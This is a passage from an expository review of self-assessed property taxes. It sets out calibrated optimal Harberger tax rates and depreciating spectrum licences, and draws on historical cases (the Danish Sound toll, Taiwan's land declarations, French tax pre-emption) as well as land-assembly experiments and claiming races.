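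Governments can also require investment as a condition of a licence. As *Depreciating Licenses* notes, American oil leases require "prudent operation", and many radio licences oblige the holder to build a network within a set time. Weyl and Zhang point out that the right investment often depends on local circumstances that the government doesn't know.

### How large the gains and losses might be

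To estimate the best tax rate, Weyl and Zhang in 2016 chose inputs for their repeated model that matched facts about real markets. They discounted the future at about 5 percent a year and assumed that the spread of buyers' valuations, measured by the standard deviation, was 20 percent of the average. Other researchers had found roughly this figure in auctions of highway contracts and oil drilling rights, though the figure for timber auctions was about 50 percent.

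They based the yearly turnover of 5 percent on data for manufacturing plants and for houses, which sell about once every 13 years. They were mainly interested in public resources such as fisheries and oilfields, but found no suitable figures for them and expected resource rights to trade more often than plants or houses.

For investment, they assumed that improvements lose 15 percent of their value each year and account for 40 percent of an average asset's value. They based the 40 percent on studies of how secure property rights affect the value or productivity of land, housing and water. Because those estimates ranged from 1 to 70 percent for farmland alone, they also tried other shares.

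The table gives the best tax rate in each case and the gain as a percentage of the total value the asset would create without a tax.

| Share of value from investment | Best rate if owners lose interest gradually | Gain | Best rate if owners can lose interest suddenly | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6% | 8.7% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
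| 70% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

In the main case, with a 40 percent share and a gradual loss of interest, moving assets to better users added almost 5 percent and lower investment subtracted 0.9 percent. Weyl and Zhang report gains of 1 to 7 percent, excluding the 8.7 percent gain for assets that need no investment.

The 2.5 percent tax implied by Weyl and Zhang's half-turnover rule achieved at least three-quarters of the possible gain in all eight cases, while a 5 percent tax did slight harm under some extreme assumptions. The rule is useful because the best rate depends heavily on the investment share, which is poorly known. But these results come from a model, and none of its inputs comes from a working Harberger tax. Weyl and Zhang also extrapolate from their main estimate to a gain of about 1 percent of GDP a year if the tax covered all capital. That figure is much more speculative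 because it applies one set of assumptions to everything from oilfields to family homes.

Posner and Weyl's suggested range of 5 to 10 percent is higher than most of these results. They took it from an earlier draft of Weyl and Zhang's paper and thought it nearly optimal for many assets, including houses. In the later calibration, the best rate reached 5 percent only when investment made up a tenth of an asset's value or less. Weyl and Zhang cite an estimate that investment makes up about 25 percent of the value of American housing, and they think sudden changes in owners' plans describe housing better than gradual ones. On those assumptions, the best rate for houses would be between 2.9 and 4.6 percent, below Posner and Weyl's range.

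### Depreciating licences

The proposed rates for radio spectrum are higher still. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) suggest charging 10 to 20 percent a year on a new kind of permanent licence, called a depreciating licence. In its basic form, the charge is a Harberger tax. They expect holders to declare roughly what their licences are worth, which would require a 10 to 20 percent chance each year that a buyer would pay the true value.

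They also say that the licence would protect long-term investment because it never expires. Weyl and Zhang's formula suggests that this protection would be weak for some investments. If an investment pays off in ten years and would be equally useful to any later holder, the current holder would keep 31 percent of the benefit with a 10 percent charge and only 9 percent with a 20 percent charge. She would lose much less of the benefit from equipment that she could take with her or that nobody else could use.

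Milgrom and colleagues also describe an auction version closer to existing American practice. Every three years, the holder would bid against other companies for her own licence. At a 10 percent yearly rate, she would pay about 30 percent of the final price if she won and receive about 70 percent if she lost. Weyl and Zhang chose an auction for the final version of *Depreciating Licenses*, published in 2022. Their 2018 draft still had owners declare their own values, with a rate based on how often licences changed hands.

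In the final design, the charge is a percentage of the second-highest bid. Suppose the workshop were under such a licence at a rate of 10 percent, and its owner bid $150,000. If the only other bidder offered $120,000, she would keep the workshop and pay $12,000. If he offered $160,000, he would buy it for $150,000, of which she would receive $135,000 and the government $15,000. When she wins, her charge is based on the other bidder's offer, so a high bid costs her less than a high declaration would under a Harberger tax.

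Weyl and Zhang's 2021 manuscript gives a single numerical example instead of repeating the 2016 calibration. In that example, the best rate is about 34 percent per auction and the gain is about 2 percent, and the manuscript describes both figures as illustrative. They can't be compared directly with the earlier yearly rates, because the manuscript doesn't specify how long a period lasts and the owner's incentives are different.

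### Why the best rate is usually too low for honesty

Under a Harberger tax, an owner declares her true value when the tax rate equals the chance that someone would pay that value. This still holds when the tax is capitalised into asset prices, because the tax lowers buyers' valuations along with hers. But a government that wants assets to be as productive as possible should choose a lower rate. A small cut from the honest rate prevents a few sales that would have added very little value, but it brings back some investments that are clearly worth making.

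Posner and Weyl calculate that if the honest rate is 30 percent, a 10 percent tax brings roughly five-ninths of the benefit from better use of assets that a tax at the honest rate would bring, with only one-ninth of the harm to investment. However, the lower tax makes declarations less accurate. In the earlier one-period example, where the honest rate was 40 percent, an owner taxed at half that rate declared 140 for an asset worth 120.

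Removing investment from the calculation doesn't quite end the conflict. In Weyl and Zhang's simulations, the tax rate that put assets to their best use was still below the rate at which owners' declarations were accurate on average. They think this is probably because a few owners value their assets very highly, and a higher rate makes those owners sell too often.

Depreciating licences sharpen the conflict between honesty and investment. The holder bids more than her true value at every rate below 100 percent. At 100 percent she bids honestly, but she is only renting the asset one period at a time and has no reason to make improvements that later users would share. A Harberger tax can make a particular owner declare honestly at a much lower rate, so it discourages less investment. If that rate is 5 percent and an improvement's benefit is immediate, she keeps 95 percent of the benefit.

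The conflict is mildest for assets that nobody had to produce. Tideman and Mecherikunnel cite land, radio frequencies and airport landing slots, where a well-run tax doesn't reduce the supply. A government could charge the honest rate on bare land without losing much investment, but the honest declaration would be far below the untaxed value if buyers were common. Suppose a plot brings in 10 a year, and there is a 40 percent chance each year that someone would pay its owner's reservation price. The honest rate is then 40 percent, and at a 5 percent discount rate the owner truthfully declares about 22 for land that would be worth 200 without the tax.

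## What happened when only the government could buy at the declared value?

Under a Harberger tax, owners have reason not to understate an asset's value because many potential buyers could force a sale. In Denmark, Taiwan and France, only the government could buy at the declared value, so the risk of a sale depended on how often officials used that right. In Taiwan they hardly ever did, and in most rounds of declaration the majority of owners declared about the lowest value that carried no risk of a forced sale.

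### The Danish Crown at the Sound

From 1429 to 1857, the Danish Crown charged a toll on foreign ships passing through the Sound, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. A royal fort overlooked the strait at Helsingør (Elsinore), where it is only four kilometres wide. For centuries the toll was the Crown's most important source of income (Haan, Heijnen and colleagues, 2008, *De speltheorie van de Sonttol*). Each ship at first paid a fixed sum, but in 1567 King Frederick II introduced a charge on the value of the cargo, usually 1 or 2 percent.

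Officials could not easily value the cargo in a full hold, so they asked the skipper to declare its value. He paid the toll on that value unless the king chose to buy the cargo at the declared price.

The same economists analyse this rule in *Sound taxation?* (2012). They treat it as a game between a skipper, who knows what his cargo is worth, and the Crown, which knows only what cargoes are worth on average. The skipper declares a value, and the Crown either collects the toll or buys the cargo. If it buys, the skipper pays no toll. In one equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the Crown buys with probability

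q = τ / (1 + τ)

whatever the skipper declares, and the skipper declares

p = v / (1 + τ)

Suppose the toll is 2 percent and a cargo is worth 10,200 dalers. The skipper declares 10,000, and the Crown buys one cargo in 51. The table shows what other declarations would cost him.

| Declared value | Cost if the Crown collects the toll | Cost if the Crown buys the cargo | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
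| 5,000 | 100 | 5,200 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15,000 | 300 | −4,800 (a gain) | 200 |

The average cost is always 200, so the skipper has no reason to prefer one declaration to another. He stays at 10,000 because the Crown would probably respond if skippers made a habit of declaring anything else. If they regularly declared half the value of their cargoes, the Crown would make far more by buying every one. If they regularly declared too much, it would never buy and would collect the higher toll. At 10,000 the Crown earns 200 whether or not it buys, so it is willing to buy at random.

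The game has many other equilibria, most of them more complicated, but in all of them the Crown's average revenue equals the average cargo value times τ/(1 + τ). A king who wanted to collect 2 percent of the true value could therefore set the toll at about 2.04 percent and ignore the understatement. Harberger's 20 percent margin was harmless to a tax office for the same reason.

The result is less useful for learning what a particular cargo is worth. In the equilibrium above, an official could recover the true value by adding 2 percent to the declared one, but this relies on the skipper declaring that exact figure when he gains nothing by doing so. His incentive would be much stronger if the Crown already knew the cargo's value from inspecting it. The Crown would then buy whenever its profit exceeded the toll, and the skipper would declare 10,000 to prevent this, since any other figure would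 cost him more.

If the Crown bought a cargo, it would also have to store the goods and find new buyers, and the goods might be worth less to the king than to the skipper. Haan and colleagues report that the Crown could still collect the net revenue it wanted.

The model requires one purchase in 51, which is not a count of how often Danish officials bought. The right to buy evidently did not end false declarations, since *The Sound Toll at Elsinore* (2018), a history of the toll, has a chapter on fraudulent declarations in the eighteenth century.

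A low toll on passing cargoes requires few purchases, but a yearly tax on land would require many more. If the same rule applied at a tax rate of 5 percent, the government would have to buy one plot in 21 every year. Within 15 years it would have bought more than half of all plots at least once.

### Sun Yat-sen's plan for land

In 1905, Sun Yat-sen, later the first president of the Chinese republic, began campaigning for a similar land policy. Schiffrin (1957), in *Sun Yat-sen's Early Land Policy*, argues that Sun was concerned mainly with the problems capitalism might one day bring to China, and much less with the rents peasants were then paying. Sun took his ideas from Western writers, including the American reformer Henry George, who wanted to tax away the income landowners receive merely from owning land. Sun expected land in growing cities to rise enormously in value and wanted the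 public to receive the increase.

Sun needed a starting value for every plot. England had an official valuation office and an appeals procedure, but he doubted that this would work in China, where people dreaded dealing with government offices. He proposed that owners declare their own values. The state would tax them on those values and could buy the land at the same price at any time. He expected the two rules together to keep declarations honest.

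Sun also wanted the declared value to be permanent. If an owner declared 10,000 yuan and the land was worth a million decades later, the other 990,000 would belong to the public. Owners would keep any value added by their own improvements.

Under this rule, the declared value is the most the owner can ever receive for the bare land, whoever buys it. Suppose the tax is 1 percent and she discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Declaring one more yuan costs her a hundredth of a yuan every year until she sells, and then brings her one more yuan if the land has risen enough. She gains from this if she expects to sell within about 37 years, or within about 14 years if the tax is 5 percent. An owner who expected a city to grow around her fields would therefore declare a value closer to their future price than to their present one. The state's right to buy would not deter her, because she would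 be glad to sell at that price.

Much later, economists returned to the plan in papers such as *An analysis of Dr. Sun Yat-sen's self-assessment scheme for land taxation* (Niou and Tan, 1994). By then Taiwan had tried a weaker version of the plan for several decades.

### Taiwan's 80 percent floor

Sun's party, the Kuomintang, governed Taiwan after losing the mainland in 1949, and in 1954 it enacted a statute based on his plan for urban land. Lam and Tsui (1998), in *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture*, list its four parts: an official assessment, a tax on the declared value, an optional government purchase at the declared value, and public enjoyment of later increases. The government first applied it in about 60 urban areas in 1956 and later extended it.

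Local committees published an official value for the land in each area, and owners then had a limited time to declare their own. If an owner declared less than 80 percent of the official value, officials asked her to declare again. If her new figure was still too low, the government could buy the land at that price. As under Kaldor's amendment, she could correct a low declaration before she risked losing the land.

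The government made little use of this power. Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) reported that purchase at the declared value "was not effected because of technical difficulties". Landowners also knew that the government could not afford to buy much land. An amendment in February 1964 then let officials leave the land with an owner who had declared too little and tax her on the official value instead. The amendment removed most of the government's reason to buy, and many legislators protested that it departed from Sun's teaching.

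The government could have paid for expensive land mostly in bonds. Under the 1968 statute, printed in the presidential gazette as *實施都市平均地權條例* (1968), an owner received the first NT$33,000 in cash, then a growing share in land bonds, and only bonds for anything above NT$200,000. An owner who had declared NT$500,000 would have received about NT$62,000 in cash. These terms made a purchase cheaper for the government in the short run and more unpleasant for a large landowner, but neither effect mattered much while purchases were so unlikely.

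The official returns show how owners responded. The percentages are shares of all the plots declared in each round.

| Round | Plots declared | Below 80% of the official value | From 80% to just under the official value | At the official value | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 762,330 | 0.09% | 65% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 1968, mostly revaluation | 800,317 | 0.06% | 80% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 1970, newly covered towns | 314,705 | 0.14% | 68% | 31% | 0.4% |
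| 1977, newly covered land | 8,312,846 | 0.09% | 49% | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1978, newly covered remote areas | 1,318,899 | 0.07% | 9% | 87% | 3.5% |
| 1978, revaluation | 4,656,505 | 0.08% | 82% | 16% | 1.8% |

In the first three rounds, the 80 percent column consists of declarations at exactly 80 percent. Almost nobody declared less, so the floor clearly influenced owners, whether they feared a purchase or just saw no benefit in being taxed on the full official value. But the declarations revealed hardly any of the owners' private knowledge about value. In 1968, 99.6 percent of them equalled either the official value, which the officials' own committee had estimated, or four-fifths of it. From these, officials learned only which of the two figures each owner had picked.

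Collecting this information took a great deal of work, although Harberger had expected self-assessment to cost almost nothing to run. For the 1964 declarations, according to Taiwan Review, the land bureau mobilised 12,000 workers and kept its offices open until eight in the evening, and most clerks worked until midnight near the deadline. The magazine called the results satisfactory because owners of 97 percent of the urban land had declared.

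### Why Taiwanese owners declared so little

Several legal scholars have proposed that when a government takes private land for a road or a school, it should pay the value the owner had earlier declared for tax. American authorities instead estimate the market value at the time. Taiwan had a similar arrangement to the proposed one, and Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, used data from 1954 to 1977 to test whether it compensated owners accurately. He found that most owners declared less than the market value, and therefore less than the land was worth to them. He considers this rational and attributes it mainly to the probability of a taking, which was much lower than the tax rate. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he summarises his Taiwanese studies as showing "systematic under-compensation".

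After the 1964 amendment, tax rates ran from 1.5 to 7 percent, with a 1 percent rate for small plots on which the owner lived. For honesty to be the owner's best choice, the government would have had to buy roughly one plot in 67 every year at the 1.5 percent rate, and one in 14 at the 7 percent rate, which applied to the most valuable holdings.

The route of a road also doesn't depend on what the owners along it have declared. Owners therefore understate their values more than they would if anyone could buy, since a lower price would then attract more buyers. Suppose the official value of a plot is NT$100,000, the tax rate is 1.5 percent, and the owner thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that the government will take her land. By declaring NT$80,000, she saves NT$300 a year in tax and loses an average of NT$40 a year in compensation. Because the chance of a taking is the same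 at any price, every further reduction would also save her more than it cost. She would keep lowering her declaration until something else stopped her, which in Taiwan was the 80 percent floor.

The comparison is also a reason against basing compensation on owners' declared values in other countries. A government could make owners more honest by cutting the tax rate to the probability of a taking, but in this example that would be only 0.2 percent. If it kept a higher rate, owners would declare low values to save tax, and the few whose land was taken would be underpaid.

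Most landowners faced a tax and almost no risk of a purchase, so they understated their land's value. Owners who expected the government to take their land had reason to overstate it. The land law exempted plots reserved for roads and other public uses from tax, so their owners could declare as much as they liked at no cost and then wait for compensation. In 1958 the legislature stopped this by forbidding them to declare more than the official value. The 1964 statute, printed in the presidential gazette as *實施都市平均地權條例* (1964), kept the cap.

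### A sale that was likely to happen

Taiwan kept part of Sun's rule about future gains. When land changed hands, the government taxed the increase in its value, at rates of 30 to 100 percent under the 1958 rules. Under the 1977 law, it measured the increase from the value declared in 1964 or, for land that came under the scheme later, from the first declaration. A low first declaration therefore meant a higher tax bill when the owner sold. Later declarations affected only the yearly tax.

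Suppose an owner is making her first declaration for the plot with an official value of NT$100,000. The yearly tax is 1.5 percent, and the tax on gains is 30 percent. Declaring NT$80,000 saves her NT$300 a year, but when she sells at a profit, the government will tax another NT$20,000 of gain, which costs her NT$6,000. Ignoring interest, she would have to keep the land for 20 years before the low declaration paid off.

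The returns from 1977 and 1978 fit this reasoning. Among owners making a first declaration, 45 percent chose the full official value in 1977, and 87 percent of those in the remote areas did so in 1978. Among owners whose land was only being revalued in 1978, the share was 16 percent. The tax on gains may not explain the whole difference, because the groups differed in other ways too, with much of the newly covered land being rural. Still, the tax gave the many owners who expected to sell their land one day a reason to declare more, even though hardly any owners expected the government to buy it.

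In 1986 the legislature decided that the government would treat any owner who made no declaration as having declared 80 percent of the official value. Almost all owners then stopped making declarations. In the 1978 revaluation, owners had made them for 99.96 percent of plots outside the capital. In 1987 they did so for 1.24 percent of plots in the whole country, and in 2010 for 2,747 plots out of more than 19 million. Self-assessment remained in the law, but the tax was now based mainly on official values, which had fallen far below market prices. Official values averaged about 14 percent of normal sale prices in 2000 and 22 percent in 2010, so an owner who made no declaration in 2000 was taxed, on average, on about 11 percent of the land's sale price.

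### Taipei's empty plots

Taiwan's government did force some purchases in the early 1980s, under a separate power over building land that owners left empty. These cases were unrelated to low declarations, but they show how owners reacted when they believed the government would buy, and how officials used the power.

In 2026 the Control Yuan, the body that investigates misconduct in Taiwan's government, published an inquiry into the purchases. Land prices had soared around 1980, and a survey had found 8,142 vacant building plots in Taipei. The city ordered the owners of about 4,200 of them to build within a year. Many waited to see whether the penalty would be an extra tax or a forced purchase, and when the year ended in June 1981, 81 percent of the land by area was still empty. The national government then announced that the only penalty would be forced purchase. Two years later, 19 percent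 of the land was still empty.

The city bought 117 plots in the meantime, less than a tenth of the 1,347 that had remained empty, while a great deal of building took place. The fall does not measure the effect of the threat alone, because the city had also given some owners more time and many would have built eventually. Unlike with the land declarations, officials had announced a purchase policy, applied it to a visible list of plots and started buying within months.

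The Control Yuan was nevertheless very critical. It argued that the city should first have tried the extra tax, and that it had ignored good reasons for not building, such as lawsuits and disputes between co-owners. It was particularly concerned about one plot whose registered owner was the daughter of Fu Chao-shu, a newspaper publisher who had clashed with the government and gone abroad. She had asked for more time because of a lawsuit over a mortgage. The city extended her deadline and then bought the plot in 1983 for NT$14.6 million, which left her with NT$6.5 million after taxes. The city failed twice to auction the land, then sold it in 1987 for NT$27.7 million.

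The Control Yuan strongly suspected political persecution and asked the government to examine the case, though it did not treat the motive as proven. It was suspicious partly because officials had taken 117 plots and left more than a thousand others alone. An owner who loses her land in this way will naturally ask why they chose her. Under a Harberger tax, a private buyer might also choose a plot for personal reasons, but he would have to spend his own money and could not prevent others from buying the rest.

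### The French tax office as buyer

France gave its tax office a right to buy property that had recently been sold. A buyer paid registration duty on the price in the contract, so he and the seller could save money by stating a lower price and settling the rest privately. Under Article 668 of the General Tax Code, the tax office could step in within six months of registration if it considered the price too low. It took over the property and paid the buyer the contract price plus 10 percent, along with his costs.

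The premium left some room for safe understatement, as Harberger's did. Someone who paid 110,000 francs and recorded 100,000 would get his money back if the office bought the property. The risk of understating by more depended on how often the office used its power. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hentrich v. France* (1994) reports 26 purchases in the whole country in 1980, and 88 between 1980 and 1986.

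Even if only 100,000 French properties had changed hands in 1980, the tax office would have bought about one in 3,800. Suppose a buyer paid 200,000 francs for a house and declared 150,000. If the tax office took the house, he would receive 165,000 francs and lose 35,000. At those odds, his average loss would be about 9 francs, far less than the duty he would save by not declaring the other 50,000.

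The French government told the court, however, that it used the power only when a price was manifestly too low, mainly to deter others and to stop such prices from becoming a benchmark for later sales. A very low price was therefore much riskier than these odds suggest, while a slightly low one was probably quite safe. Unlike Taiwan's owners, who knew the threshold, French buyers had to guess it, because it existed only in the tax office's own valuations.

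Liliane Hentrich and her husband bought 6,766 square metres of land in Strasbourg in May 1979 for 150,000 francs. In February 1980 a bailiff informed them, without further explanation, that the tax office considered the price too low and was taking the land. The couple asked the Strasbourg court to have an expert value the property, and complained that neighbouring land had sold at almost the same price without any intervention. The court refused, saying the office was free to use its power as it wished. It said the 10 percent premium existed because some of those affected would not have tried to evade tax, since a price could also be low out of ignorance or kindness.

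In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France had violated Hentrich's right to property and her right to a fair hearing. The court objected that the office had used its right of purchase "arbitrarily and selectively", in a way that people could scarcely foresee, and had given her no effective chance to show that the price was fair. It accepted that preventing tax evasion was a legitimate aim and did not object to a state's right of purchase as such, but it added that France had other ways to deal with evasion, such as claiming the unpaid tax and imposing fines.

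They also held that the price plus 10 percent and costs was not enough for someone who had bought her property without fraudulent intent. Dissenting judges considered this compensation proportionate. The later history of the land supports the majority, because Hentrich also lost the gain in its value after 1979, whatever the fair price had been then. Building became possible there in 1981, and by the time of the judgment the land was worth about 330 francs per square metre, or 2.2 million francs in all.

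The ruling would be a problem for the random purchases in the model of the Sound Dues. A government that buys with a fixed probability takes property from honest and dishonest owners alike, and it cannot give any of them a reason. Haan and colleagues acknowledge that people may object morally to this when the property is land or a home, but point out that the owner is paid.

A government that must justify each purchase has to show that the declared value was too low, which requires its own valuation. In June 1987, France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, required the tax office to state the facts behind its opinion of the price, so that the buyer could contest them. At the time of the Strasbourg judgment seven years later, the office had not bought another property.

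## What happens when any buyer can force the sale?

When private buyers can force a sale, assets change hands, unlike in Taiwan, where the government almost never used its right to buy. But owners still misstate their values. In the main laboratory test, almost all owners declared more than their property was worth to them, even though the tax made honesty their best choice. Outside the laboratory, horse racing has used a form of forced sale for about a century, and a few online projects have copied the Harberger tax directly.

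### Four sellers and a developer

DeSantis and colleagues studied land assembly, in which a developer needs all of several neighbouring plots. Each group in their experiment had one buyer and four sellers. In experimental dollars, each plot was worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to its seller, and the four plots together were worth between $300,000 and $1.25 million to the buyer. Participants knew these ranges but not one another's values. Sellers received one real dollar for every 16,500 experimental dollars they earned.

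The experiment had 210 student participants and three versions with 30 negotiations each. In the control, the sellers could chat with one another and tell the buyer what price they wanted. The buyer then made binding offers, which each seller could accept or refuse. Bargaining could last up to five rounds, and every extra round reduced the buyer's earnings by five percentage points.

In the declared-value version, the sellers had 20 minutes to chat before each named a binding price. A computer program replaced the human buyer and bought all four plots if their total price was below the program's value for them. The sellers paid tax under Plassmann and Tideman's schedule, which makes declaring the true value the best choice, and they had a tool that drew graphs of their tax and expected earnings. In the remaining version, sellers paid tax on the offers they had refused.

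All three versions used the same 30 sets of values. In 24 of them, the land was worth more to the buyer than to the sellers, so a purchase was worthwhile.

| | Control | Tax on refused offers | Declared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who held out | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Average amount they held out for | $53,702 | $26,454 | $73,607 |
| Worthwhile purchases completed | 50% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
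| Share of possible gains achieved | 41.1% | 50.2% | 92.3% |
| Buyers' total gain | $0.2 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Sellers' total gain | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |

In the declared-value version, 94.2 percent of sellers declared more than their true value. One group, in which every seller asked for at least $1 million, raised the average overstatement. Without that group, the average was $41,538, about a third of a typical plot's value. An error of that size would be serious for anyone using the declarations to measure the sellers' wealth.

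The table shows more holding out among declared-value sellers than among the others, but the measures differ. A control seller counted as holding out only if she refused an actual offer above her value, adjusted for tax, so a seller who never received such an offer could not be counted. Control sellers also asked for high prices, averaging about $199,000, far more than any plot was worth to its owner.

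### Why the sellers overstated

As in the earlier example with two owners, neighbours could lower one another's tax by overstating their values. A seller who declared $40,000 too much lost about $840 on average, but she lowered the tax of a neighbour who honestly declared $125,000 by about $5,300.

The sellers would have done best by agreeing to each declare at least a third of the buyer's maximum value, or about $417,000. Any three declarations would then add up to at least that maximum, so a sale would be impossible and nobody would owe tax. DeSantis and colleagues calculate that a seller with a plot worth $125,000 would keep the full $125,000 under this agreement, compared with $31,250 if everyone was honest. The difference was about $5.70 in real money. The experimenters refunded each group's tax to a different group of sellers, so nobody could increase her own refund by declaring more.

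The chat logs show that sellers discussed the tax advantage of declaring high values in only three of the 30 groups, and only one group realised it could avoid the tax completely. Most sellers assumed they were supposed to sell for more than their plots were worth. They usually agreed on a total below the buyer's expected value, which gave them a better than even chance of a sale.

So collusion over tax explains little of the overstatement. Misunderstanding probably explains more, but the sellers also had very little to gain from being accurate. In this experiment, a seller who overstated by $41,538 lost about $900 in experimental money on average, worth between 5 and 6 US cents. Someone who found the graphs confusing, or enjoyed trying for a high price, lost almost nothing by ignoring them. A seller of real land would have much more at stake and might hire an adviser who understood the tax.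 She would also have more to gain from colluding with her neighbours.

People have misstated their values in simpler experiments too. In 2004, Parco and Rapoport tested a form of bargaining that paid a bonus for reaching a deal. If the bonus was large enough, honesty was each person's best choice whatever the other side did. The bonus led to more efficient deals, but people were still much less honest than the theory predicted. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, a later study of the same problem, considers whether people have an innate bias towards strategic misstatement, even when it harms them.

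### Was it the tax that helped?

Most of the worthwhile purchases succeeded because the overstatements were too small to stop them. Excluding the group that asked for millions, groups asked for an average of about $168,000 more than their plots were worth. In 83.3 percent of the worthwhile negotiations, the land was worth over $168,000 more to the buyer than to the sellers. The program also never bought land that was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer.

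The sellers in the control also asked for too much, but they faced a human buyer who could get discouraged. They refused 65.5 percent of offers above $140,000, even though any such offer would have left them better off. Buyers gave up early in a quarter of the worthwhile negotiations. A buyer who bought three plots but couldn't get the fourth had to resell the three for $100,000 each, and buyers lost money in 19 of the 30 negotiations. The program didn't face this risk because it bought either all the plots or none.

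The declared-value version also reached a decision in a single round. DeSantis and colleagues estimate that the cost of delay accounts for almost half of the difference in gains between it and the control. Sellers in the declared-value version also paid a new tax, lost the right to refuse a sale, and no longer had to bargain with a person. The better results could have come from any of these changes.

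*Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022) is better suited to measuring the effect of the tax, because sellers in its control also declared prices, but their declarations did not affect their taxes. The experiments tested two taxes, one with a complicated schedule that makes honest declaration the best strategy and one with a simple flat rate.

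Both taxes led to more purchases and larger gains than the control, but the effects were either statistically insignificant or temporary. The taxed groups still completed far more purchases than groups in earlier experiments where buyers faced costly delay or limited money. This suggests that much of the 2018 improvement came from replacing bargaining with binding prices, and the tax contributed much less.

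That is more encouraging for land assembly than for honest valuation. A developer only needs a total price below what the land is worth to her, so the sellers can all overstate their values and still complete an efficient sale. Valuing a particular plot requires an accurate declaration from its owner, and the sellers in 2018 rarely gave one. The same research team ran all these experiments, and the buyer who could force a sale in 2018 was a computer program that followed a fixed rule.

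### Taxing owners on the offers they refuse

In 2008 Thomas Miceli, Kathleen Segerson and C. F. Sirmans proposed a rule similar to Kaldor's amendment, and the 2018 experiment tested it too. Owners do not declare a value under this rule. If an owner refuses an offer above her property's assessed value, the tax office taxes her on the amount of the offer, because the property must be worth at least that much to her.

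Every plot in the experiment started with an assessed value of $100,000 and a tax rate of 10 percent. If a seller refused offers of $120,000, $135,000 and $130,000 and then kept her plot, she paid tax on the highest offer, $135,000, which raised her bill from $10,000 to $13,500. The buyer's offers were binding, so she couldn't blame the higher tax on an insincere bid.

The rule barely changed the lowest price a seller should accept. A seller who valued her plot at $125,000 should have taken any final offer above $115,000 in the control and above about $113,600 under the new rule. The rule had more effect on a seller holding out for a large profit, since refusing an offer of $160,000 raised her tax by $6,000.

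Sellers held out about as often as in the control, but on average for only half as much. Part of the difference could be due to lower offers from buyers, because the experimenters measured the amount by the highest offer a seller refused. But sellers also asked for less, about $164,000 on average compared with $199,000 in the control. Buyers rarely gave up early, and they completed 79.2 percent of the worthwhile purchases.

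The increase in overall gain over the control was much less impressive and not statistically significant. Negotiations took just as long, and the extra purchases mostly offered smaller gains. In the half of the worthwhile negotiations with the largest possible gains, buyers succeeded two-thirds of the time with or without the rule. In the other half, their success rate rose from 33.3 to 91.7 percent with the rule.

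*Land Assembly with Taxes, Not Takings* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) returned to this rule as an alternative for places where voters would not accept forced sales. Its results for the control and the new rule are almost identical to the working paper's, so the article seems to reanalyze the same negotiations and should not count as a replication. It concludes that governments should still prefer self-assessment if politically possible, because it produced larger gains. The 2022 experiments weaken that argument, since they found no lasting and significant benefit from the self-assessed taxes.

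Taxing refused offers would be easier to introduce, however. Developers would only have to report their offers, which they would want to do because the threat of a higher tax helps them buy, and no official would have to estimate sale probabilities. But the simpler rule reveals less about value. A refused offer of $135,000 shows only that the owner wanted more than that, and the rule provides no information about how much owners value their property if they never receive an offer.

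### Horses for sale at the race's price

In a claiming race, any licensed owner can buy a competing horse at a price fixed for the race. The horse's current owner chooses which race to enter, so she effectively picks a declared value from the prices on offer. In the selling race, an older version, owners set the price themselves.

The Retired Racehorse Project's *The Claiming Game* explains an owner's choice of race with a horse worth $5,000. If the owner enters it in a $1,000 race, it has a good chance of winning against much cheaper horses, but someone will probably buy it for $1,000 and the owner will lose $4,000. If she enters it in a $10,000 race, nobody is likely to buy it, but it will face better horses.

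The prospect of winning less prize money, rather than a tax, discourages the owner from overstating the horse's value, so the racecourse doesn't have to estimate the chance of a sale to set the right penalty. The arrangement works because a race tests the quality that gives a horse much of its value. A similar contest would be hard to design for buildings or stakes in private firms.

The incentives can balance at a price other than the horse's true value. Suppose the owner of the $5,000 horse enters it for $4,000, with a 6 percent chance that someone buys it. The low price loses her $60 on average, which a better chance of winning the prize could easily outweigh. A much lower price would be riskier, partly because more people would want to buy the horse.

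Private buyers use their right often enough for owners to take it seriously. Commonwealth, a company that sells shares in racehorses, reports on its help page *How Does a Claiming Race Work?* that buyers claim about 4 to 7 percent of the horses entered. This rough industry figure is per race. At those rates, a horse that ran in ten claiming races a year would have roughly a one-third to one-half chance of being sold.

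Many of these owners are probably happy to sell. America's Best Racing's *#TheAction* (2016) points out that an owner who enters a horse in a claiming race must be willing to lose it, which other people may take as a sign that she doubts its ability. The owner knows more than a buyer about the horse's health and recent training. If she knows it is worth less than the claiming price, she will be pleased when someone buys it. Canadian Thoroughbred reports that racing authorities have recently changed the rules to protect buyers whose new horse may be unsound after the race.

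The basic theory assumes that the buyer knows what the asset is worth to him. When he doesn't, a forced sale still deters an owner from declaring less than she knows the asset is worth, but it doesn't stop her from offering a bad asset at the price of a good one. In claiming races, buyers can protect themselves by claiming fewer horses or by paying only low prices. Either response makes it safer for the owner of a good horse to understate its value.

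One small set of results suggests that buyers don't find many bargains. Daily Racing Form followed horses claimed during one season at Churchill Downs, a racecourse in Kentucky. Of the 114 that had raced again, only 11 won their next race. The columnist had expected 15 to 20 percent to win because some of the new trainers were skilled, and concluded that many of the former trainers had been right to race the horses at those prices. A $2 bet on each horse would have returned an average of 88 cents, so bettors overrated the horses too.

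These results are only an indirect measure of the horses' values, because a new owner may enter a good horse in a harder race, and a single race is a poor test of a horse that could run for years. Income also varies greatly from horse to horse. Neibergs and Vinzant (1999), in *Maximum-Likelihood Estimates of Racehorse Earnings and Profitability*, estimated that the average expected prize money for Kentucky claiming horses was $25,267, but under their fitted distribution almost two-thirds of the horses would earn less. Buyers and owners can therefore disagree widely about a horse's price even when both are honest.

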